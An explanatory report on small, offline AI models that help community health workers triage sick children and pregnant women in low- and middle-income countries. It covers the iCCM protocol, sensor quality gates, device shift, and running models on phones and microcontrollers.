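# Low-Power AI for Clinical Triage by Community Health Workers in Low- and Middle-Income Countries

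## What triage by community health workers involves

Community health workers are lay people who give basic care in their own communities after weeks or months of training. Many low- and middle-income countries rely on them to reach families who live far from a clinic. Part of their job is triage, or sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Engineers have begun to build artificial intelligence (AI) models small enough to help with this sorting on a phone or a cheap sensor, without a network connection. These models use a measurement, such as a cough recording or a reading from a finger clip, to produce a score for the presence of an illness.

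Community health workers follow a written protocol when they triage sick children. This protocol, integrated community case management (iCCM), covers pneumonia, malaria and diarrhoea in children from two months to five years old. It is the community counterpart of Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced for clinics in the mid-1990s.

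### One visit to a sick child

An iCCM visit follows a fixed order, which WHO's *Integrated management of childhood illness* (2014) sets out in a chart booklet for places where HIV or tuberculosis is common. The worker starts by asking the caregiver what is wrong and for how long. The worker asks about cough, fever, diarrhoea (three or more loose stools in the last 24 hours), blood in the stool, and convulsions, and whether the child has stopped drinking or feeding or has vomited everything.

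The worker then examines the child, counting breaths for a full minute if the child has a cough. The worker also checks whether the lower chest pulls inward as the child breathes in (chest indrawing), whether the child is unusually sleepy or unconscious, and whether both feet are swollen. From the age of six months, a coloured strap around the upper arm shows how well nourished the child is, and red is the worst reading.

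Some of these findings are danger signs, and a single one calls for urgent referral whatever else the worker finds. The booklet's list includes:

- cough or diarrhoea for 14 days or more, or fever for seven
- blood in the stool
- convulsions, inability to drink or feed, or vomiting everything
- chest indrawing, or unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness
- a red arm strap, or swelling of both feet

A child without danger signs gets treatment at home. The worker treats fast breathing (50 or more breaths a minute before the first birthday, 40 or more after) as pneumonia and gives five days of amoxicillin. For a recent fever in a malaria area, the worker does a rapid blood test and gives antimalarial tablets if it is positive. For diarrhoea, the worker gives oral rehydration solution and ten days of zinc. The worker checks on the child again three days later and refers the child if there is no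 improvement.

When referring a child, the worker gives a first dose of medicine, writes a note for the clinic and helps the family find transport. In a worked example from WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), the health worker tells the mother of a boy with a danger sign to keep breastfeeding on the way and to cover him lightly so that he does not get too hot.

The worker decides using only the caregiver's answers, visible signs, and three simple instruments: a timer, a strap and a malaria test.

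### Why severe illness goes unnoticed

Few of the children a community health worker sees are severely ill. *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* (Matte, Ntaro and colleagues, 2023) reports danger signs in 229 of 18,430 recorded visits in a mountainous part of western Uganda, about one in 80. *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia* (Miller, Amouzou and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Ethiopian health posts surveyed saw an average of 16 sick children a month. At the Ugandan rate, such a post would see a child with a danger sign about once every five months.

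That rate is probably too low, because it comes from the workers' own registers, which omit any sign that nobody noticed. Blood oxygen is a firmer measure. A reading below 90% on a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger or toe, calls for urgent referral. *Prevalence of hypoxemia among sick children, aged under-five years, seeking healthcare* (Awasthi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found such readings in 90 of 23,560 sick children at rural clinics in northern India, or about four in 1,000. Low oxygen was rare, but children who had it were far more likely to die. The study recorded 22 deaths in the following week or so. Eleven were among the 279 children it could trace whose oxygen had been below 94%, and the other 11 were among more than 20,000 children with normal readings.

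The danger signs do not identify these children well. *Hypoxemia, hypoglycemia and IMCI danger signs in pediatric outpatients in Malawi* (Thunberg, Zadutsa and colleagues, 2022) reports oxygen readings for 2,634 outpatients aged up to 12. Seventeen had readings below 90%, and only four of them (24%) had one of IMCI's general danger signs (convulsions, vomiting everything, inability to drink or feed, lethargy or unconsciousness). Danger signs were slightly more common among children with normal oxygen, at 29%. The group of 17 is small, and the signs came from clinic staff's ordinary notes, which may have been incomplete, since staff recorded a breathing rate for only about one child in ten. Even so, a worker who follows the protocol perfectly would miss some children with dangerously low oxygen.

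Most workers do not follow the protocol perfectly, and their training is short. The Ugandan volunteers had one week of iCCM training. Ethiopia's health extension workers are community health workers with a salary and a year's training, but they still missed checks and managed some children incorrectly. Miller and colleagues watched them examine 257 children, and a second clinician re-examined each child. The workers checked 62% of the children for all four general danger signs. They managed 64% of all the children correctly, but only 34% of the severely ill. Four years later, Daka, Wordofa and colleagues (2020) observed 620 consultations in four Ethiopian regions for *Quality of clinical assessment and management of sick children*. Workers asked about danger signs in 53% of consultations, counted breaths in 74% of children with respiratory complaints and did a malaria test in 55% of those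 they judged to have a fever. Consultations took 21 minutes on average, so haste is not an obvious explanation. In both surveys the workers knew they were being watched, so their usual practice may be worse than these figures suggest.

Children's breaths are hard to count because children wriggle and their breathing is shallow and irregular. *Accuracy of non-physician health workers in respiratory rate measurement* (Khan, O'Donald and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that compared health workers' counts with a reference, usually an expert's own count. In the median study, 39% of counts fell within two breaths of the reference and 67% within five. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in the child's breathing, since in many of the studies the expert counted a little later. But if a one-year-old takes 43 breaths a minute and the worker counts 38, the child will not get the antibiotic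 that the protocol calls for.

Finally, workers sometimes see the problem and do not refer. Miller and colleagues found that Ethiopian workers referred 54% of the children who needed referral, and suggested that some workers expected the family not to go and preferred to treat the child themselves. The Ugandan registers show no referral for 52 of the 229 children with danger signs. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* reports that 23 workers in the same district gave the right drug in 94% of malaria cases, but referred 44% of the patients they should have referred under the local protocol after a negative malaria test.

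### Triage, screening and diagnosis

People often use "triage", "screening" and "diagnosis" loosely, but they are different tasks, and an AI tool can do well at one and badly at another. Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and where. Screening means looking for a condition in people who have not come for help with it. Diagnosis means identifying the illness. In an iCCM visit, the worker does all three by checking for danger signs (triage), testing for malaria (diagnosis), and putting an arm strap on every child over six months, whatever the complaint (screening). Emergency departments use "screening" more narrowly, to mean checking whether a new arrival might infect others.

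Four measures describe how well any of these tests performs. The table applies Khan and colleagues' pooled accuracy for detecting fast breathing to 1,000 hypothetical children, 100 of whom have it.

| | Fast breathing | Normal breathing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the worker | 78 | 126 | 204 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 774 | 796 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the worker flags, here 78 of 100, or 78%. The other 22 are false negatives, or missed cases. Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the worker does not flag, here 774 of 900, or 86%. Positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged child has the condition, here 78 of 204, or 38%. Negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged child does not have it, here 774 of 796, or 97%.

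Predictive values depend on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 children had the condition, which is closer to the rate for severe illness. The worker would find eight of them and wrongly flag about 139 other children, so only about 5% of the flags would be correct. Nearly every unflagged child would be free of the condition, but that is weak reassurance, because a worker who flagged nobody would also be right about 990 of the children. A developer can trade missed cases against false alarms by moving the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient.

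Health workers' accuracy varies by illness. *Health Extension Workers' diagnostic accuracy for common childhood illnesses* (Getachew, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2019) used the same Ethiopian survey as Daka and colleagues. It found a sensitivity of 89% for diarrhoea, which the caregiver usually reports, but 59% for respiratory infection and 39% for malnutrition. Specificity was above 90% for all three, so these workers seldom raised false alarms, and their errors were mostly missed cases.

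### What an AI tool has to improve on

A model should be compared with a health worker who has the protocol and its instruments. Simpler forms and more hands-on training can improve that baseline. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, community health workers had to fill in seven overlapping forms. Langston, Wittcoff and colleagues (2019), in *Testing a simplified tool and training package*, cut these to four, built them around pictures and left more of the six-day course for practising on patients. Workers with the new package had nearly three times the odds of treating a child correctly, and each assessment took about 11 minutes less. The study was not randomised and the workers with the new package had more schooling, though the analysis adjusted for that.

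Decision-support software with no learned model is another alternative. It leads the worker through the protocol by fixed rules, one question at a time. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* found that clinic staff in Tanzania who used such software checked 46% of the main IMCI symptoms and signs, compared with 26% in ordinary clinics. *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care* reports a much larger change in Somalia, where the share of children checked for every danger sign rose from 0% to 99% after the software was introduced. The Somali study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and both studies took place in clinics. If a tool combines fixed rules with a classifier, a gain like this could come entirely from the rules.

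There are also paper triage charts for patients of all ages. WHO's *Interagency Integrated Triage Tool*, written with the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières, sorts people into red (see immediately), yellow (see soon) and green (can wait). On the form for patients aged 12 and over, the user looks first for red criteria such as unresponsiveness, then for yellow ones such as recent fainting, and then for high-risk vital signs, such as an oxygen reading below 92%. Unlike the older South African Triage Scale, the tool does not require the user to add up a score.

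*Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* (Mitchell, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, nearly all of it from Papua New Guinea. In three emergency departments, the chart identified 70%, 71% and 78% of patients with time-critical illness. Triage took from about one and a half to three and a half minutes, and newly trained staff, including community health workers, agreed closely with an outside expert. It is less clear whether triage charts save lives, because the studies that found fewer deaths compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced one.

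The chart is for emergency units, where patients are sicker on average than children seen at home, so its 70–78% sensitivity is only a rough benchmark for home visits. Even in a hospital, this carefully designed paper tool misses more than a fifth of the most urgent cases.

### From sensor to treatment

An AI tool is one part of a longer sequence called the care cascade, and patients drop out at every step. A sensor records something about the patient, such as sound, light or movement. A model turns the recording into a score, and a score past a set threshold produces a flag. The health worker then decides whether to act on the flag. If the worker refers the patient, the family has to reach the facility, and the facility has to have the staff, drugs and oxygen for treatment.

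A study of a classifier's accuracy cannot show by itself how many more patients will get care, because severely ill patients can be lost at every step from sensor to treatment. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six links (sensor, model, threshold, health worker, referral, treatment) kept 80% of the severely ill patients who reached it, about 26 in 100 would be treated. A perfect model would raise that to about 33.

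### What is in use

Most AI tools for community health workers are still pilots, and most are not small models. Miller (2025), in a mapping updated in April 2026, counted 38 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Twenty-six (68%) were active pilots, seven were expanding, and one, Afya-Tek, had reached national scale as part of Tanzania's national community health system. Twenty-two programmes (58%) used large language models or other generative AI. Twelve used traditional machine learning, and nine used computer vision for tasks such as reading ultrasound or malaria slides. Some programmes used more than one kind of AI. Only 11 had any peer-reviewed evidence.

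Miller's later *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs* lists 44 programmes, 23 of which use a language model. The most common tool is a chatbot that answers the worker's questions from a set of guidelines. The number of programmes claiming national scale has risen from one to eleven, but this is poor evidence of real growth, because the programmes made the claims themselves and Miller found that several described a single district or a funded plan to expand. The two rigorous trials of language models in the mapping had disappointing results.

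Miller did not count how many of the tools need a network, but many must, because models like GPT-4 run on their makers' servers and the phone only sends the question and displays the answer. That is a serious limit in the villages where triage matters most. The phone also needs charging, and Saida Shisia Odour, who supervises community health workers in Kakamega County, Kenya, told a panel in Geneva that "in remote areas there is no power" (Igoe, 2025, *Can AI help lighten the load for community health workers*).

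## Cheap sensors and the quality of what they record

The care cascade starts with a recording, which a community health worker often makes in a family's home with cheap equipment, poor light and a restless patient. A model that works well on clean hospital data can fail on recordings like these. The table lists the main sensors, the signal each one picks up, and the usual problems with its recordings.

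| Sensor | Physical signal | What the model receives | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | Red and infrared light through a finger or toe | Oxygen percentage and pulse rate | Movement, cold hands, a clip of the wrong size |
| Phone camera | Visible light | A photograph | Blur, darkness, distance, reflections, cropping |
| Digital stethoscope or phone microphone | Sound from the heart, lungs or a cough | A short audio clip | Crying, talking, rubbing clothes, poor contact |
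| Hand-held Doppler | Ultrasound echoes from the moving fetal heart | An audio signal | Loose cable, interference from phones, wrong position |
| Hand-held ultrasound | Ultrasound echoes from tissue | Video | Fetus out of view, probe not touching the skin |
| Portable X-ray | X-rays that pass through the chest | A digital image or a photographed film | Patient turned or off-centre, poor photograph of the film |

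A worker can act on a pulse oximeter's reading without a model by applying the 90% cut-off for referral. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than blood that does not. The oximeter compares the absorption of the two at each pulse and converts the ratio into a percentage. It needs a steady pulse in a still finger, which is hard to get from a small child with cold hands.

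A phone camera adds no cost, but the quality of the photograph depends heavily on the person holding the phone. In rural Guatemala, birth attendants photographed the display of a blood-pressure monitor at each home visit. They were trained to use the app, which showed an outline to help them line up the picture. *Automated image transcription for perinatal blood pressure monitoring using mobile health technology* reports that 5,944 of 7,205 photographs (82%) were of poor quality. Human annotators still transcribed the numbers from these photographs, so people can read some pictures that are hard for software.

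A digital stethoscope records heart and lung sounds through a microphone pressed to the chest. Software often turns the sound into a picture of how loud each pitch is from moment to moment, and the model classifies the picture. Crying and talking overlap in pitch with the heart and lung sounds, so a filter cannot remove them cleanly. *Passive Smartphone-Microphone Phonocardiography for Joint Maternal-Fetal Cardiac Well-Being Monitoring* (2026) proposes using a phone's own microphone, with no extra hardware, to record the heart sounds of mother and fetus, as a nearly free substitute for a $2,000 Doppler unit. The evidence is one woman's recordings of herself in late pregnancy, which is not enough to tell how well the method would work for a health worker with many patients.

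A hand-held Doppler sends ultrasound into the abdomen, and the beating fetal heart shifts the pitch of the echo, which the device plays as sound. The transducer that midwives use in Guatemala plugs into a phone through an audio cable and costs $10, compared with $2,000 to $60,000 for ultrasound imaging machines, according to *Real-time quality feedback on Doppler data for community midwives using edge-AI* (Motie-Shirazi, Nikookar and colleagues, 2025). Emory Medicine Magazine's *Every Mother, Every Baby* prices the midwife's whole kit, with phone, Doppler, blood-pressure cuff, pulse oximeter and speaker, at about $200.

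### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen more often in people with darker skin. The most likely reason is that melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the device's light, and makers have calibrated their devices on small groups of volunteers, few of them dark-skinned. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from adults in American hospitals. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks safe, the blood sample showed a level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

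Those patients were adults, most of them very ill, and the study recorded race rather than skin tone, so the figures do not carry over directly to children with pneumonia in a village. Readings that are too high are still a concern. If a child's true oxygen level is 88% and the clip reads three points too high, the screen shows 91% and the worker does not refer the child. A second reading will not help, because the device will repeat the error.

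The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that pulse oximeters may be less accurate on dark skin. Its 2013 guidance had asked makers to test an oximeter on at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that asks for at least 150 volunteers across the range of skin tones. The guidance is not binding, and the draft excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of the cheapest ones. Health programmes in other countries benefit only if they buy devices whose makers have done the larger test.

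### How a blind sweep works

In an ordinary pregnancy scan, a sonographer finds the right view of the fetus on the screen, freezes the picture and measures the head, belly and thigh bone. Learning this takes months of supervised practice. A blind sweep does not require that skill, because the worker records the ultrasound by moving the probe along fixed lines and does not have to find or interpret anything. Slides from the Gates Foundation (2025), which funds such tools, describe a design that shows no conventional image on the screen and runs its model on the phone or tablet.

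The main use so far is to estimate gestational age (how far along the pregnancy is). Several treatments depend on it. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, the plan for a study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, gives the example of low-dose aspirin, which women at risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) should start before 20 weeks. A midwife also needs to know gestational age to tell whether a woman has gone into labour too early.

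Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022), in *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings*, describe a version from Google Health that works as follows.

1. The worker makes six sweeps over the abdomen, three vertical and three horizontal. Each takes about ten seconds.
2. The software cuts the video into clips of 24 frames, about a second each.
3. For each clip the model gives an estimate of gestational age and a feedback score, which measures how reliable that estimate is likely to be.
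4. The software averages the estimates and gives more weight to the reliable clips.

The method works because the lines cover the whole abdomen, so some clips will show the fetus's head or belly wherever it lies. High-scoring clips tend to show these parts, and low-scoring clips tend to show no fetus.

Step 4 weights the age from each clip by one divided by its variance, which is the square of the expected error. The final estimate is Σ(gᵢ/σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²), where gᵢ is the age from clip i and σᵢ is its expected error. Suppose one clip gives 170 days with an expected error of 4 days, and another gives 190 days with an expected error of 12 days. The weights are 1/16 and 1/144, a ratio of nine to one, so the final estimate is 172 days, compared with 180 for a plain average.

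### What novices have achieved with it

The first large results date from 2022. *AI Estimation of Gestational Age from Blind Ultrasound Sweeps in Low-Resource Settings* (2022) used sweeps from 4,695 women in North Carolina and Zambia. The model's average error was 3.9 days, against 4.7 days for a sonographer's measurements. Gomes and colleagues tested sweeps by novices, midwives in Zambia with eight hours of training. Estimates from these sweeps had an average error 0.6 days smaller than that of the sonographers' measurements, with a confidence interval from 1.7 days smaller to 0.5 days larger. Two sweeps, which take about 20 seconds, were enough to stay within the researchers' preset one-day margin.

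The second model is closer to triage. It flags babies who are not lying head down in the last three months of pregnancy, since this can make birth dangerous. On the novices' sweeps of 189 women, it flagged all 21 such babies and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. With only 21 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina built their model for estimating gestational age into the software of Butterfly Network's battery-powered probe. UNC School of Medicine's *FAMLI Publications* lists a 2024 study in which novices used the combination on 400 pregnant women and estimated gestational age as accurately as expert sonographers. The worker enters the height of the womb, applies gel and follows the guided sweeps, and the estimate appears in under two minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Butterfly Network's gestational age ultrasound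 AI tool*. The US clearance of March 2026 covers pregnancies of 16 to 37 weeks, and health workers in Malawi and Uganda already use the tool.

The newest field results come from a Google Research study published in July 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*. The team adapted an existing model with data from 120 women in Chicago, then tested it on 192 other women there and 193 in Nairobi. Five operators who had never used ultrasound made the sweeps. The average error was 4.1 days in Chicago, 4.3 in Nairobi and 4.2 overall, compared with 4.5 for the standard assessment. The model therefore kept its accuracy in Nairobi without local tuning, though the three operators there are a small sample of the people who might use it.

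Most of these operators worked in clinics or research projects, where someone could charge and replace the probe. Conditions are harder in ordinary services. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) sets out an evaluation of the Butterfly tool in six antenatal clinics in Zambia's Lusaka Province. Nurses, midwives and clinical officers do the scans, and the evaluation tracks whether they keep doing them, how long a scan takes and whether the woman understands the result. The paper lists known obstacles to ultrasound in such settings, including heat that damages probes, unstable electricity and trained staff who leave. Many women also first come to a clinic late in pregnancy, when scans date the pregnancy less exactly.

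### Rejecting a bad recording

A quality gate is a model that checks a recording before a second model scores the patient. If the recording fails, the app shows the likely cause and prompts the worker to record again. The fullest account of a quality gate comes from the Guatemalan Doppler project, which had a serious problem with bad recordings.

The midwives in that project are Indigenous women who attend births in the rural highlands. Nineteen of them recorded fetal heartbeats during a randomised trial, after four half-day training sessions and an exam. In an earlier study in the same project, about 40% of the midwives' recordings were of low quality. The files were too big to send over a weak connection, so staff backed them up by USB once a month and didn't notice bad recordings until long after the midwife had left the woman's house.

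*Improving the quality of point of care diagnostics* introduced the first version of the gate in 2018. Its successor, a neural network, appears in Motie-Shirazi, Sameni and colleagues (2023), in *Point-of-Care Real-Time Signal Quality for Fetal Doppler Ultrasound*. The software cuts the sound into windows of 3.75 seconds and turns each into a picture of pitch over time. The network then gives the window one of five labels, four of which point to a fault that the midwife can try to correct:

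- "Silent" usually means that the cable is loose at the Doppler end.
- "Talking" usually means that the cable is loose at the phone end, so that the phone's own microphone records the room, including voices and animals.
- "Interference" is a buzz, mostly from another mobile phone nearby.
- "Poor" covers movement by the mother, fetus or midwife, or a badly placed probe.

The fifth label is "good". The table shows how many windows of each kind the network labelled good in recordings not used to train it.

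| Label from human listeners | Windows | Passed as good |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22,008 | 21,831 (99.2%) |
| Poor | 9,874 | 72 (0.7%) |
| Interference | 1,626 | 85 (5.2%) |
| Talking | 5,975 | 29 (0.5%) |
| Silent | 17,260 | 0 |

Overall, the gate let through 186 of 34,735 bad windows, about one in 190. It was weakest on interference, for which it had the fewest examples. When the researchers trained it on about half of the recordings, the older method, based on 17 hand-picked features of the sound, did better on interference but worse on good and poor windows.

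These figures overstate the gate's performance, because the test left out hard cases that a midwife's phone would have to label. Three engineers labelled the recordings in pieces of 0.75 seconds, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the good, poor and silent classes, the researchers kept only pieces on which all three agreed. They also dropped 23,929 pieces that at least two engineers had marked "unsure".

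In their 2025 paper, Motie-Shirazi and colleagues build the gate into an Android app that gives the midwife feedback while she records. They present it as a demonstration that the method is technically feasible. A field trial still needs to measure how much the feedback reduces the 40% share of bad recordings, the result that matters most for the women.

### Why an ungradable recording is never a negative

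Some recordings are still unusable after a second attempt, and the easiest mistake in designing an app to handle them is to treat "no illness detected" and "no usable recording" as the same result.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. On usable recordings, the model flags 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. One recording in ten is unusable, and a second attempt gives a usable one four times out of five.

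| What happens after an ungradable recording | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| The app counts it as negative | 19 | 81 |
| The worker refers the patient | 9 | 171 |
| The worker repeats it, then refers if it fails again | 10 | 106 |

Counting ungradable recordings as negative doubles the number of missed cases. Immediately referring everyone with an ungradable recording avoids this but sends 90 more healthy people to the clinic. Repeating the recording first catches nearly as many ill patients and refers far fewer healthy people. If 40% of recordings were ungradable, as in the early Guatemalan data, an app that counted them as negative would miss 46 of the 100 ill patients. A study that left these recordings out of its analysis would still report a sensitivity of 90%.

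The real harm is probably greater than in this example, which assumes that bad recordings are equally common among ill and healthy patients. A child in shock has cold fingers and a weak pulse, so the oximeter may show no reading. A very breathless child may not lie still for the stethoscope. In the Doppler recordings, silence usually means a loose cable, but it can also mean that the fetus has died. A gate that uses only the audio cannot distinguish the two. If the recording is still silent after the midwife has checked the cable and moved the probe, the woman needs a referral that day.

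Rates of ungradable recordings vary widely. In the Google study, the software rejected 1.8% of sweeps in Nairobi and 7.9% in Chicago. According to AuntMinnie, the Nairobi operators had six hours of hands-on training, while the Chicago operators had a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration. The longer training may explain the lower rate in Nairobi, but the women and the clinics also differed. The Guatemalan figures were far higher, at about 40% for Doppler recordings and 82% for photographs of blood-pressure monitors. These two figures are not directly comparable, because a photograph could count as poor and still be legible, but both come from home visits, where community health workers do most of their work.

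### When the equipment changes

A model learns from recordings made with particular equipment, so the same patient can get a different score when the camera, detector or film changes. This is called device shift. Unlike a bad recording, a recording affected by device shift looks normal to the worker and passes the quality gate.

The first Guatemalan gate labelled a window "silent" if the sound varied by less than a fixed amount, but Motie-Shirazi and colleagues point out that the right amount may differ between devices. With a quieter Doppler, a healthy heartbeat could count as silence. The neural network was meant to adapt better, but its F1 score for good windows, which penalises both wrongly passed and wrongly rejected windows, fell from 99% in Guatemala to 93% on five recordings from a hospital in Leipzig, Germany.

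The clearest measurement of the effect comes from chest X-rays. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores an X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. Most of it accepts only the digital file from the X-ray machine, but many clinics still print X-rays on film. Genki, a program from the Indian company DeepTek, also accepts a phone photograph of the film. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested Genki on X-rays of 1,466 adults from mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, 58 of whom had tuberculosis. They printed every digital image on film, photographed the film with a Samsung phone, and compared Genki's scores for the photographs with its scores for the digital images.

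The photographs hardly changed the scores of people with tuberculosis, whose median was 0.78 from the digital file and 0.75 from the photograph. Among people without the disease, the median rose from 0.01 to 0.03 and the 75th percentile from 0.05 to 0.15. The software therefore scored photographs of healthy chests as slightly more abnormal than the original images.

The area under the curve, which measures how well a score ranks ill people above healthy ones across all thresholds, was 0.94 for digital files and 0.92 for photographs, a difference that could be chance. But with thresholds set to find 53 of the 58 cases (91%), specificity fell from 89.3% for files to 81.1% for photographs. Among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis, that means about 266 needless sputum tests instead of about 151. Finding those 53 cases required a threshold of 0.20 for files and 0.23 for photographs, so the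 threshold needs to be chosen again when the equipment changes.

Even on photographs of film, Genki was more accurate than local clinicians, who would otherwise read the X-rays in most of these clinics. Ten local clinicians who read the digital images found 79% of the cases on average, with a specificity of 85%. At the same sensitivity, Genki had a specificity of 92% on photographs. The comparison included only 58 cases, and people whose first two X-ray readings were both normal had no sputum test, so the study could have counted some people with tuberculosis as healthy.

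The photographs were also better than a busy clinic would produce. The researchers worked in a darkened room, with the film on a light box and the phone on a tripod about half a metre away. Codlin and colleagues say the effect of room light, a tilted phone or a poorer camera is unclear, and suggest that developers add a check that prompts the user to retake poor pictures. In Guatemalan homes, 82% of photographs were poor, which is a reason to expect a larger loss in practice.

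A change in how people scan can reduce a model's accuracy more than a change of format. In *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare*, Barrientos, Pérez and colleagues (2025) tested SonoNet, an established network that recognises standard views of the fetus in ordinary scans, on blind sweeps of a dummy abdomen. It labelled only 30% of frames correctly. A different network that they retrained on such sweeps reached 93%.

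Even that figure overstated the network's performance on new recordings. Eight rural Guatemalan midwives swept the dummy after an hour's training, and the retrained network identified 77 head views in their videos, whereas specialists found 40. One likely cause is that the researchers added neighbouring, nearly identical frames to the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so near-copies of training frames could end up in the test set.

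Cheap hardware does not always cause a large shift. Gomes and colleagues scanned 155 women with both a standard ultrasound machine and a low-cost probe, and the low-cost probe added less than half a day to the average error. Their training data included sweeps from both kinds of device, which may explain the small gap. A programme that switches to a probe or phone outside the training data cannot assume the gap will be small until someone records the same patients with the old and new devices and compares the scores.

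## Running a model on a phone or microcontroller without a network

Once a recording has passed the quality gate, a model turns it into a score. Running a trained model on new data in this way is called inference. A remote server can do it, but only when the phone has a signal. An edge device (a phone, tablet, laptop or microcontroller that runs the model itself) works without a signal and keeps the patient's data on the device. But the model has to fit in the device's memory, and the battery has to last until the worker can charge it.

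### Three classes of hardware

A microcontroller is a complete computer on one chip, like the one inside a digital thermometer. The table compares it with a low-cost Android phone and a clinic computer, which may be a laptop or a small board designed for AI.

| | Microcontroller | Low-cost Android phone | Clinic computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (RAM) | 128 KB to about 1 MB | 4 to 8 GB | 8 to 32 GB |
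| Storage | 1 to 4 MB | 64 GB or more | 256 GB or more |
| Power while running a model | Milliwatts, at most about 0.5 W | About 5 W or more | Up to about 40 W |
| Rough price | A few dollars | $100 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Largest practical model | Image or sound classifier of 0.5 to 3.5 MB | Language model with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Language model with 8 to 12 billion parameters |

The microcontroller figures, including the 500-milliwatt upper limit for the class, come from *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) and *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026). The 40 W figure comes from tests on a Jetson, a small AI board, in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026). The board's graphics processor drew 29.7 W and its main processor 8.1 W while a model took in an image. The prices are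 accurate only to an order of magnitude.

On a microcontroller, storage holds the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Working memory holds everything that changes while the model runs, so a network can fit in storage but still need too much working memory to run. Designers have become good at working within these limits. Somvanshi and colleagues describe MCUNet, a 0.51 MB network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 68.7% accuracy. MobileNetV2, a standard phone network nearly seven times the size, reaches 71.8%. A microcontroller could therefore plausibly run a quality gate or a simple sound classifier inside a stethoscope, but not a language model.

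In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) successfully ran eight language models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. Only those with up to about 3 billion parameters replied quickly enough for conversation. In early tests on mid-range and cheap phones, the models did not run reliably because the phones had too little memory and overheated. Slightly larger models may still be usable in a clinic, since a health worker may be willing to wait longer than someone chatting with an assistant.

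### Making a model smaller

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Most networks come out of training with 32 bits (four bytes) for each parameter, and 8-bit quantisation replaces each with a whole number from −128 to 127. The formula is

q = round(x ÷ S) + Z

where x is the original number, q is the stored one, S is the step size and Z is the whole number that stands for zero. To use the stored number, the device computes S × (q − Z), which is close to x but rarely equal to it.

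Suppose the parameters in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.55. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives S = 0.01, and Z is −28. A parameter of 0.437 becomes round(43.7) − 28 = 16. When the device converts it back, it gets 0.01 × (16 + 28) = 0.44, an error of 0.003. No parameter in the layer can be off by more than half a step, or 0.005. The device rounds intermediate results the same way, using a range the engineer estimates by running sample recordings through the network. If the samples don't resemble the recordings made in use, the range will be wrong and the errors larger.

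The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes for each.

| Model | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 14 MB | 7 MB | 3.5 MB | 1.75 MB |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |

The classifier fits on any phone, even at 32 bits per weight. The language model fits on a cheap phone only at about 4 bits per weight. Even then, it takes more than 2 GB of memory in practice, because some parts stay at higher precision and the app needs memory for the text it is processing. The 4-bit model in MAM-AI, an offline assistant for nurse-midwives, takes about 3.3 GB while it runs.

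Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, often those closest to zero. Removing half of the classifier's parameters would shrink it to about 1.75 MB, with the rest stored at 8 bits each. This saves space only if the engineer removes whole blocks of the network or uses a file format that leaves out the zeros, since a stored zero otherwise takes as much space as any other number.

In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one's full set of scores, which hold more information than a label of "ill" or "healthy". Somvanshi and colleagues describe TinyBERT, a distilled language network that kept 96.7% of the original network's performance on a standard test at less than a seventh of the size, and ran 9.4 times as fast.

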